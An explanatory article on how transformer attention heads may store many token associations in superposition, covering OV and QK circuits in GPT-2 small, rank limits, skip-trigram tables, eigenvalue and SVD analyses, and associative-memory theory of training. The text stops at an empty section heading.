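# Superposition and storage capacity in the attention heads of language models

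## What an attention head does and three meanings of superposition

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It carries information from one position in a text to another. In neural network research, superposition means storing more items in a vector space than the space has dimensions, by letting the items' directions overlap a little. Researchers first developed the idea for the vectors inside a network, then asked whether attention heads do something similar. They asked whether the small matrices of one head hold hundreds of learned links, such as France to Paris, and whether several heads share one task. The answers matter to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's weights the procedure it carries out, because much of that field describes networks head by head.

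### One sentence through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, and interpretability researchers have analyzed it perhaps more often than any other language model. It has 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. The vectors that pass between its layers have 768 dimensions, and each head works in a smaller space of 64 dimensions. Suppose the input is "The capital of France is".

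The model splits the sentence into five tokens, here one per word. For each token it looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers, the embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the position. Each position then has one running vector, which every layer reads and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is, at any depth, the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added.

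Each layer has two parts, and the heads come first. Take one head at the last position, "is". It multiplies the residual stream there by its query matrix, which gives a query of 64 numbers, and it multiplies the stream at each of the five positions by its key matrix, which gives five keys. The dot product of the query with a key, up to a constant factor, is the score of that key's position. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the five scores into weights that add up to one. The head also computes a value vector of 64 numbers at every position, averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by its output matrix to get back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the stream at "is". If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds

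$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

at position $i$. The query and key matrices, together the QK circuit, decide where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, decides what it writes once it attends there. All 12 heads of a layer do this in parallel, and their outputs simply add up.

The second part of the layer is the MLP layer, which processes each position separately. It passes the stream at that position through 3,072 neurons with a nonlinear function and adds the result back at the same position. After the twelfth layer, the model performs the unembedding, which takes the dot product of the final vector at "is" with a learned vector for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

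Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced this task in GPT-2 small, with 15 countries in 15 phrasings of the prompt. They applied the unembedding to the stream after each layer to see which token it favoured. The country's name became noticeable at the last position in layer 9 (they count layers and heads from zero), and the capital overtook it in layer 10. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's contribution to the final stream with its average over all the prompts, which removes the identity of the country. Head 8 in layer 9 (L9H8) and head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0) mattered most for the right answer. Both attend mainly to the country token and carry the country's name to the last position.

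L9H8 also performs part of the step from France to Paris. When Lv and colleagues passed the residual stream at the country's position through the head's OV circuit and read the result with the unembedding, the correct capital was among the five highest tokens. The MLP in layer 10 does most of the rest. The model still gives the right capital an average probability of only 5.53%, partly because its last layer shifts probability towards safe continuations such as "not".

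### Features as directions

Researchers look for meaning in the directions of the residual stream, which are unit vectors that can point anywhere in the space, rather than in its 768 coordinates. The choice of coordinates is arbitrary, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would give the same model. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is plural" or "the text is about Zambia", and the usual hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction. When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is active. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

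A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 features if their directions must be at right angles to one another. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. In one example, the network had two dimensions for five features. When all the features were usually active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon.

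If the pentagon's five directions have length one, we can read each feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. When only feature 1 is active, its reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and those for the two far corners are −0.81. The nonzero readings for inactive features are interference. The toy network ends in a function that sets negative numbers to zero, which removes the −0.81 readings, and a small negative offset removes most of the 0.31.

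When features 1 and 3 are active together, each reads as only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads as 0.62. The scheme fails completely on that input. But if the five features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, two or more coincide on only about 2% of inputs, and the network gains three features in exchange for those errors. Sparsity makes this a good trade. The trade improves in a space of many dimensions, because two random directions there are almost always nearly perpendicular.

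Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, because it needs a nonlinear step to filter out the interference. An OV circuit is linear, so if it stores overlapping items, a later MLP layer or the final softmax has to do that filtering. The researchers studied toy networks on synthetic data, however, and they call it very unclear what generalises to real networks.

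### Three claims under one word

When applied to attention heads, "superposition" can refer to several logically independent claims. One, which we can call superposition within a head, is that a single OV circuit stores many associations along overlapping directions. Suppose a head's only job is to attend to a country's name and raise the logit of its capital. There are about two hundred countries and the head has 64 dimensions, so the countries' directions inside the head cannot all be at right angles. Suppose also that the value matrix sends each country to its own random direction, and the output matrix raises each capital's logit in proportion to how far the resulting vector points along its country's direction. When the head attends to "France", it raises the logit of Paris by 1. It also shifts the logit of every other capital up or down, typically by one eighth. The largest of these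 errors is about a third, so Paris still gets the largest increase. This head has a single, easily described job and does it without help from other heads.

L9H8 looks like a natural candidate, but the country experiment does not show whether it is one, because 64 dimensions have enough room for fifteen countries to each have a direction at right angles to all the others.

A different claim is that one head does several unrelated things. For example, a head might link the two parts of a year when the tokenizer has split "1776" into "1" and "776", and also attend from each line break to the previous one to help measure the length of the line. If it writes the two results along perpendicular directions, later layers can read either without interference from the other. Such a head is polysemantic, even though nothing in it overlaps and no other head is involved. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and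 colleagues (2026) found these two behaviours and a third in one head of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they have not determined whether superposition is involved.

Luger and colleagues also explain why the two ideas are easy to confuse. Much of the early work on superposition dealt with neurons. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has two meanings, they can't be distinguished in later layers without information from other neurons, and relying on other neurons in this way is already superposition. But a head writes into a space of many dimensions, so it can keep its meanings distinct by itself.

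The remaining claim is about work that several heads do jointly, and it starts from a limit on what one head can do. A head's OV circuit receives the token the head attends to, but not the token it attends from. Elhage and colleagues noticed that, as a result, a head in a one-layer model that learns to continue "keep ... in" with "mind" and "keep ... at" with "bay" must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

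Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reported that small models trained on many such conflicting patterns spread each of them over at least two heads, and called this attention head superposition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) described how two heads can solve the problem exactly. Its example used numbers as tokens, but the scheme works as well with words. The first head always attends from the current token to itself, and it raises the logit of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". If "keep" has occurred, the second head attends to it and writes nothing, so the first head's prediction stands. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output, so the two cancel.

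Each head in this scheme follows one simple rule and stores at most two associations, which need not overlap. The two heads together produce the behaviour "predict *mind* after *in*, provided that *keep* came earlier". Someone who studied only the first head would wrongly conclude that the model always predicts *mind* after *in*.

Once they understood the algorithm, Anthropic's researchers were no longer certain that it should be called superposition. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* puts the doubt more bluntly. A computation that doesn't line up with single heads may just be an algorithm that nobody has understood yet, and it need not use nearly perpendicular directions or pack in more circuits than there is room for. The objection is sound, and it calls for a stricter definition. Superposition across heads requires that several heads carry out a behaviour jointly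 and that each of them also takes part in other behaviours.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a later toy model that fits the stricter definition better. Researchers generated five artificial attention computations, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. The model arranged the five computations across the two heads in a geometry much like that of the earlier toy models, provided that the OV circuits were sparse.

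### Three views of a head

These claims rest on three views of what a head is. The first is that a head is an associative memory, a matrix that holds many input-output pairs. For example, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) lists mappings from subjects to attributes found in the parameters of individual heads. The second is that a head is a unit with a nameable job. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified "Name Mover Heads" in GPT-2 small, which supply the recipient's name in sentences about one person giving something to another. The third is that a head is a fragment of computations that several heads share. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues for this view with evidence that removing one component of the query weights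 in a small model weakened attention to recent tokens in several heads of a layer at once.

Researchers can disagree about what a single head does, as they have with L10H0. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a list of heads in the giving task that labels L10H0 a Name Mover. Lv and colleagues found the same head moving the names of countries, saw that it was active in a variety of other tasks, and concluded that it works more like an amplifier for whatever answer the model already favours. One broader description may cover all of these findings, or the head may do several things, or it may contribute to several computations that no description of the head alone would capture.

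How well a label explains a head depends on which picture we choose. If heads have jobs, "this head moves names" is an explanation that can be tested on new text. If a head is a memory, the label at best gives the general topic of its stored entries, and each entry still needs to be checked. If a head is a fragment of a shared computation, the label can be wrong, as it would be for either head in the "keep in mind" scheme.

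It also affects what happens when someone removes a head, which is the standard experiment in this field and one possible way to change a model's behaviour. Removing a head with one job should remove that job and little else. Removing a head that acts as a memory would delete the pair linking France to Paris along with every other pair in the same matrix, so changing only one fact would require editing one entry. Removing a fragment could damage behaviours nobody thought to test. In the "keep in mind" scheme, removing the second head would leave the model predicting "mind" after every "in". A removal that changes little is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that compensate when others lose their function, so a head can matter a good deal in the intact model even if removing it has little effect.

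## The value-output circuit as a table of token associations

All three views of a head are claims about the same weights, and for the simplest models we can write out exactly what those weights do. In their 2021 mathematical framework, Elhage and colleagues did this for models with one layer of attention heads and no MLP layer. Each head in such a model amounts to two tables over the vocabulary. The first gives how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. The second gives how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. If a head links France to Paris, the link should appear in the second table.

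### From one head's output to a table

A head adds $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$, so the value and output matrices affect the model only through their product, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. We could multiply $W_V$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse without changing the model's behavior. The 64 coordinates of a value vector therefore have no fixed meaning. The same holds for queries and keys. The score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, up to a constant factor, so only the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ matters.

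Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation between the QK and OV circuits with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all the attention weights, then again with those weights fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

To get from vectors to tokens, we add the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Let $t_j$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the token at position $j$, so that $x_j = W_E t_j$. If we leave out normalization, the logits of a one-layer model at position $i$ are

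$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\bigl(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\bigr)\, t_j .$$

The term $W_U W_E\, t_i$ uses only the current token, so it can capture only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The matrix in brackets is the full OV circuit of head $h$. Multiplying it by $t_j$ picks out the list of logit changes associated with the token at position $j$, and the attention weight scales that list. In the tables below, each source token has a row and each possible next token has a column.

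GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the full OV circuit of one of its heads has about 2.5 billion entries. The head's value and output matrices together contain 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 weights, about one for every 25,700 entries. The embedding and unembedding also contribute to the table, but all 144 heads share them. A head therefore can't set each entry of its table independently.

### What the rank limit rules out

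In GPT-2 small, everything a head moves from one position to another passes through the 64 numbers of the value vector. The rank of a product of matrices can't exceed its narrowest dimension, so the full OV circuit has rank at most 64, and each of its 50,257 rows is a weighted sum of the same 64 rows. Bushnaq and colleagues note that each head can only read from and write to a small subspace of the residual stream. In this model, each of those subspaces has 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and anything orthogonal to the subspace a head reads from has no effect on what the head writes.

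The effect of the limit is easiest to see in a head with only one dimension. Its value matrix reduces each source token to a single number, say 2 for France, 1 for Japan and −1 for Peru. Its output matrix has a single direction to write along. Suppose that writing one unit along this direction raises the logit of Paris by 3, raises Tokyo by 1 and lowers Lima by 2. The full OV circuit is then:

| Source token | Paris | Tokyo | Lima |
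|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Peru | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The head gets France and Peru right, but it outputs Paris for Japan. Choosing different numbers for the three source tokens wouldn't fix this, because each number only scales the same list of logit changes. The top output is the one with the largest value in the list for every token with a positive number, and the one with the smallest value for every token with a negative number. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, states the general result that a table of rank one has at most two different top outputs, however many source tokens it covers.

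A second dimension removes this limit. If the three countries are unit vectors spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle, and each capital's logit changes by the dot product of the value vector with its country's vector, then each country raises its own capital's logit by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5. The table has rank two, and all three answers are right. Wong's proof extends this to any number of points on a circle, since a unit vector's dot product with itself is larger than with any other unit vector.

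The rank therefore limits how clean the table can be, not how many source tokens can have the right top output. Raising the logit of each of two hundred capitals without affecting the others would take rank 200, more than any head in GPT-2 small has. If small errors are allowed, the number of associations the table can hold depends on how small a lead the correct answer may have over the other outputs. On Wong's circle, that lead shrinks quickly as the points get closer together, which is why he calls the construction somewhat artificial.

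### Reading the table

The obvious way to read the table is to look for the largest entries in a row. If we also look up which tokens attend most strongly to the row's source token, we get skip-trigrams, which consist of a source token earlier in the text, the current token, and the next token whose probability changes. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token raise the probability of "nes", because the tokenizer splits "Knesset" into pieces.

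Another of their examples also depends on the tokenizer, which usually includes the space before a word in the word's token. " Ralph" with a space is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph is split into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". In the table, this is a large entry linking " Ralph" to "alph".

We can't rank all skip-trigrams by strength, because attention scores from different current tokens have no common scale. A small entry doesn't prove that the model lacks an association, since another head may attend to the same token and supply it. The table is also too large to read in full, at 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database. They know how to look things up in it, but it holds too much to keep in mind.

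They therefore looked for summary statistics, especially for copying, which accounts for many of the largest entries. A head copies if attending to a token raises the logit of that same token. They tested for this using eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. For the full OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that some weighted mix of tokens raises the logits of that same mix. For example, if the mix gives plural words positive weights and singular words negative ones, attending to a plural word raises the logits of other plural words and lowers those of singular words.

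A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. In a trained one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads had the mostly positive eigenvalues expected of copying, which agreed with what they saw in the tables. Finding the eigenvalues takes little computation, even though the table is large, because the products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. One can therefore multiply the four matrices in a different order to get a matrix of only 64 by 64.

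The test can mislead about single tokens. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here contains each token's effect on its own logit, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens:

| Source token | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | −2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, both positive, yet the head lowers the logit of B when it attends to B. Elhage and colleagues note that such cases exist and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. They also considered counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. The concept of copying is also imprecise. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that carry over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying, though not of tokens.

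Singular value decomposition doesn't assume that the head copies. It writes the OV circuit as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

The vectors $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and the same is true of the vectors $u_k$. For each $k$, the head takes the component of the source position's residual stream along $v_k$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) explains the decomposition in these terms for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A head with 64 dimensions therefore acts like 64 one-dimensional heads that share an attention pattern.

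Applying the unembedding to a singular vector gives a list of tokens. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses these lists to investigate the roles of individual heads, and *Beyond Components* (2025) assigns separate functions to different singular directions within one head.

The decomposition can fail to separate associations stored in superposition, as the circle of three countries illustrates. That table has rank two, so the decomposition returns two pairs of directions for three associations, and neither pair can represent a single country and its capital. The two strengths are also equal (1.5 each), so rotating both pairs within the plane gives another equally valid decomposition. When several strengths in a trained head are close together, a small change in the weights can mix the corresponding directions in the same way. The decomposition also has at most 64 pairs, so it can't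 list a larger set of overlapping associations one by one, even if the head stores them.

### The token that does the attending

The row for a source token is the same whichever token attends to it. A different current token can change the attention weight, which multiplies the whole row, but it can't change the order of the entries. Take the earlier example of a single head that learns "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Suppose the row for "keep" raises "mind" by 3 and "bay" by 2, and the attention weight on "keep" is 0.6 from "in" and 0.4 from "at". The contributions are:

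| Text so far | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
| keep ... in | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| keep ... at | 1.2 | 0.8 |

"Mind" also ranks above "bay" after "at". If we raise the entry for "bay" until it ranks above "mind" there, it does so after "in" too. For a fixed source token, the table of current token against output is one column of attention weights times one row of logit changes, so it has rank one whatever the dimension of the head. Elhage and colleagues call the unwanted skip-trigrams "bugs" and report seeing them often in their one-layer models. They think the model probably still benefits on balance, but they did not measure how much the bugs hurt its predictions.

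Other parts of the model can partly correct the error. If the direct path from the current token adds 1 to "mind" after "in" and 1 to "bay" after "at", the right word ranks first in both cases. However, "in" now promotes "mind" in every sentence, even without "keep".

A head can make the same kind of correction by itself if it also attends to the current token. Wong gives an example with six facts. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. The input is a name followed by a relation, each a single token, and the head always gives half its attention to each. Its OV table is:

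| Source token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

For "Astrid born_in", the average of the two rows is 0 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore. For "Bernard lives_in", it is 1 for Malaysia and 2 for Singapore. The table gives all six answers correctly with a rank of only two. But a researcher who looked up Astrid would find an empty row. Her birthplace comes from the row for "born_in", which sets the default answer for anyone whose own row doesn't outweigh it. A model can therefore answer correctly even if its table has no entry for the fact.

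The usual test of such a model can miss the defaults. Wong notes that researchers normally check the facts the model trained on, not nonsensical inputs such as "Malaysia born_in". In this example, any new token with an empty row would also get Singapore as its birthplace. This is the same kind of side effect as "keep ... in bay".

### When attention to one token blocks another

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of a bigram model, which uses only the current token, and several skip-trigram models, one for each head. One critic showed that the model is not mathematically equivalent to a list of bigrams and skip-trigrams that each add their own contribution to the logits, although some readers had interpreted the description that way. Attention weights at a position add up to one, so when a head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others.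 A token can therefore switch off an association that belongs to a different token.

The critic's counterexample has only four possible texts: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The task is to predict the last letter from the first three. Neither of the first two letters helps by itself, because each occurs equally often with T and with F.

An additive list of skip-trigrams can't solve this task. Let $g$ be the total by which the list favours T over F. It is the sum of a contribution from the first letter, a contribution from the second letter, and a constant, because the third letter is always Q. It follows that

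$$g(A,C) + g(B,D) = g(A,D) + g(B,C).$$

To get all four answers right, the left side would have to be positive and the right side negative.

Two attention heads can solve the task. When attending from Q, the first head gives B a very high score, C and D a middling score, and A and Q a very low one. If B is present, it takes nearly all the attention, and since its row in the OV table is zero, the head writes nothing. If A is present instead, the head attends to the second letter and raises T for C or F for D. A blocks the second head in the same way, and when B is present, that head raises F for C or T for D.

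The two OV tables contain opposite associations for C. Their sum favours neither T nor F, and only the competition for attention determines which association takes effect. The critic suggested that something similar could happen in ordinary language models. A head might link nouns in news articles to related nouns, but when programming keywords are present, attend to them and write nothing. Its table would be the same in both settings, but the associations would have no effect in a Python file. The critic concluded that one can't understand such a model from its weights without knowing what kinds of text it receives.

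One of the framework's authors replied that he thinks of this as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared an attention score to how readily one protein binds to another. A protein that binds more strongly can block a weaker one, but describing each by how readily it binds still makes sense. He conceded that he hadn't realized the competition could produce behaviour like that in the four texts. He read the paper as claiming that heads work independently of one another, but not that the skip-trigrams within a head do. According to a footnote in the paper, the attention pattern depends on all the possible source tokens. He also defended descriptions that don't depend on a particular kind of text, because he wants to know how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data.

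The two sides agree on the mathematics. The counterexample refutes the additive list but not the OV table, because the table still gives the exact effect of each source token once we know the attention weights. However, the table doesn't show when the model will use an entry. How much this matters in a trained one-layer model remains unclear. The critic mentioned informal experiments in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a model somewhat well, but gave no figures.

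### Where the table stops being exact

The one-layer algebra leaves out several features of real language models, including position. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues add position information only when computing queries and keys, so it never reaches the OV circuit. GPT-2 adds it to the residual stream, so what a head writes can depend on the source token's position. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) accounts for this in one-layer, single-head models by splitting the OV circuit into a token part and a position part.

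Layer normalization is harder to account for. Before a head or an MLP layer reads the residual stream, GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. One can absorb all of these steps into the neighbouring matrices except the division, which depends on the whole vector at that position. When the division comes before the head reads a source token, it multiplies the token's entire row by the same number. This preserves the order of entries within the row but makes comparisons between rows unreliable.

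The model normalizes once more before the unembedding. Researchers usually estimate a head's direct effect on a logit by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding, holding the final division fixed at its value for that input. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared this estimate with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average discrepancy in GPT-2 small was 49% of the average size of the effect. Subtracting one head's output changes the standard deviation of the final vector, which rescales every other component's contribution.

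Baroni and colleagues also produced a version of GPT-2 small without the division. They replaced each standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalization layer at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. In the modified model, the two measurements agree exactly, and it predicts text almost as well as the original. Its internals are similar but not identical to the original's, so a table computed from it is only approximate evidence about GPT-2 small.

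MLP layers cause a deeper problem because they are nonlinear, so we can't multiply them into the table. When L9H8 attends to "France", the residual stream there contains the embedding plus everything that nine earlier layers have added. A table that starts from the embedding covers only part of this input. It also gives only the head's direct effect on the logits. In the capital-city task, much of the step from France to Paris takes place in an MLP layer after L9H8, so the table doesn't include it.

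A head's input also includes the output of earlier heads. If a later head moves information that an earlier head has already moved, the pair acts like one additional head, whose OV circuit is the product of the two heads' OV circuits and still has rank at most 64. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting longer chains. Elhage and colleagues found that such combinations had only a small effect in a two-layer attention-only model, but they expect them to matter more in larger models.

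An earlier head can also influence where a later head attends. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies that token. It locates that token using the output of an earlier head, which marks each position with the token before it. The induction head's OV table is an ordinary copying table and remains valid, but a skip-trigram no longer describes the head's behavior because its attention depends on more than the source token and the current token.

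The table is still useful in a model with many layers, despite these obstacles. *Copy Suppression* (2023) computed one for L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logits of tokens it attends to. The table starts from the first MLP layer's output for each token instead of the plain embedding. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten whose logits fall most when the head attends to it. The paper also examined cases in real text where the head attended strongly to an earlier token. In 78.24% of them, that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

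The table thus predicts this head's direct effect on real text fairly well, despite what it leaves out. But L10H7 treats nearly every token alike, so the check covered a single rule that holds across the whole vocabulary. The check is weaker evidence that an individual entry, such as one linking France to Paris, would match what a head does in a real sentence.

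## The view that a head is an associative memory with many entries

L10H7 applies one rule to nearly every token, but no rule of spelling or grammar leads from "France" to "Paris". A model has to learn that pair and many others from its training text and store them in its weights. On the associative-memory view, OV circuits are among the places where these pairs are stored. Each pair contributes a small matrix, and the OV circuit is the sum of these matrices.

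### Many pairs in one matrix

The construction is older than transformers. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces it to the "correlation matrix memory" that Kohonen defined in 1972. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, use it as a model of a transformer's weights. Give every input token $x$ a vector $e_x$ and every output token $y$ a vector $u_y$, all of length one, and let $f(x)$ be the output that belongs to $x$. The memory is

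$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix of rank one. It takes the dot product of whatever vector comes in with $e_x$ and writes that amount of $u_{f(x)}$. If we multiply the whole matrix by one of the stored inputs, we get

$$W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')} .$$

The first term is the correct answer, with a coefficient of one because $e_x$ has length one. The other terms are interference, which vanishes if the input vectors are all at right angles to each other. To read the answer, we take the dot product of the result with every output vector and pick the largest, as the unembedding does in a language model. When the matrix holds many more pairs than it has dimensions, Nichani and colleagues call it a superposition of outer products, and this is the mathematical meaning of superposition within a head.

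How badly do two stored pairs disturb each other? Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, worked this out in a short note of May 2023 on "weight superposition". Two features interfere in proportion to the overlap of their directions. Two weights that link features interfere in proportion to a product, the overlap of their inputs times the overlap of their outputs:

$$(e_x \cdot e_{x'})\,(u_{f(x)} \cdot u_{f(x')}) .$$

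If "France" and "Japan" overlap by 0.1, and "Paris" and "Tokyo" also overlap by 0.1, the two links interfere by only 0.01. That looks like a strong reason to expect crowded matrices to work. But the small number applies only to links that share neither an input nor an output, as we can see by computing all four scores for a memory that holds just these two pairs:

| Input | Paris | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
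| France | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| Japan | 0.20 | 1.01 |

The score of Paris after "France" is off by 0.01, as the formula predicts. The score of Tokyo after "France" is 0.20, because this false link shares its input with one stored link and its output with the other, and each stored link contributes 1 × 0.1. The right answer therefore leads its rival by 0.81 rather than 0.99. Similar words remain the main danger, though the product rule limits the noise from each of the many unrelated pairs in the matrix.

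Olah also noticed that interference between weights can help, while interference between features always seems to do harm. In the example, the extra 0.01 goes to the right answer. The effect is larger when similar inputs have similar outputs. If "France" and "Belgium" overlap by 0.5 and both link to "Europe", each link adds 0.5 to the correct score for the other country. This kind of memory stores regular associations more easily than arbitrary ones. Olah described this as preliminary thinking.

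The formulas so far allow $W$ to be any square matrix, but a head's OV circuit passes through a space with fewer dimensions than its input. Nichani and colleagues give a version for this case, in which a random matrix compresses each input vector to the head's dimension and a second matrix links the compressed vector to the output. The pairs can still be recovered, but with more interference, since random vectors typically overlap by about 1/8 in 64 dimensions and by about 1/28 in 768. The imaginary head with two hundred capitals in the opening section worked this way. For random vectors, the number of pairs that can be recovered grows roughly with the number of weights rather than the number of dimensions.

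### How training could write the pairs

That such a matrix exists doesn't mean that training finds it. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, give a reason to expect that it does. They consider a single matrix $W$ between fixed input and output vectors, trained by gradient descent to predict the next token. Each time "Paris" follows "France" in the training text, the gradient step adds a multiple of $u_{\text{Paris}}\, e_{\text{France}}^\top$ to the matrix. The multiple is the learning rate times one minus the probability that the model already gives to Paris. The same step subtracts a little of every other output, in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave it. After any number of steps, the matrix has the form

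$$W = \alpha_0 W_0 + \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, u_j e_i^\top ,$$

where $W_0$ is the random starting point and the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the data and the length of training. Gradient descent thus writes outer products and nothing else.

Writing a head's matrix as a weighted sum of outer products of token vectors is weak evidence that the head is an associative memory, because any matrix, even a random one, can be written this way once the token vectors span the whole space. Stronger evidence would be that the large coefficients belong to the pairs in the data and that reading the matrix returns the right answers.

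A real residual stream also contains much besides the token's embedding. Bietti and colleagues show that averaging in the gradient can remove the irrelevant parts. Suppose the input is a token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and the task depends only on the token. For each output, the first gradient step stores the difference between the average input for that output and the average input overall. The position vectors contribute equally to both averages, so they cancel, and one idealized step is enough to produce a nearly perfect classifier.

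They tested this view on a synthetic task. Each text is a string of 256 characters that follows the letter-pair statistics of a sample of Shakespeare, except that a few trigger characters are each followed by a character chosen at random for that string. If the trigger "a" is followed by "b" once, it is followed by "b" for the rest of the string, so the model can predict "b" only by looking back, as an induction head does. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted the characters after triggers with over 99% accuracy when the triggers stayed the same across strings and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

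Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified model in which most matrices, including the embeddings, kept their random starting values. For each trained matrix, they wrote down in advance the outer-product memory it should become. They then fed the matrix each input stored in that memory and counted how often the right output scored highest. The second head's output matrix learned its pairs even while attention was still spread evenly over the string and the model's predictions were poor. It could do so because the right character always appears in the earlier text, while any other character appears there only by chance. The key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its pairs. For a further simplified model, the researchers showed that three gradient steps, one on the output matrix and then one on each key matrix, are enough to build the induction head.

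This is good evidence that gradient descent can fill matrices with the expected pairs, but the output matrix didn't need superposition. It had to store only 65 characters in 128 dimensions, so their vectors could all be at right angles, and it was a full square matrix rather than a narrow head. Only the first layer's key matrix, which belongs to a QK circuit, needed superposition, because it had to link each of 255 positions to the position before it, also in 128 dimensions. It stored late positions more weakly than early ones, which Bietti and colleagues attribute to the triggers usually first appearing early in the string.

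Nichani and colleagues filled part of the gap by training isolated matrices on more and more pairs of random vectors. They found that a matrix could learn to store far more pairs than it had dimensions, with at least 99% recalled correctly. Later work extends the theory to more complete models. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyzes gradient training on overlapping embeddings in a one-layer model with both attention and an MLP layer. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives formulas for the contents of several transformer matrices early in training. The inputs to these formulas include how often one token follows another and which tokens are interchangeable, so the early contents resemble word-pair statistics rather than a list of facts.

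### The head as a small language model

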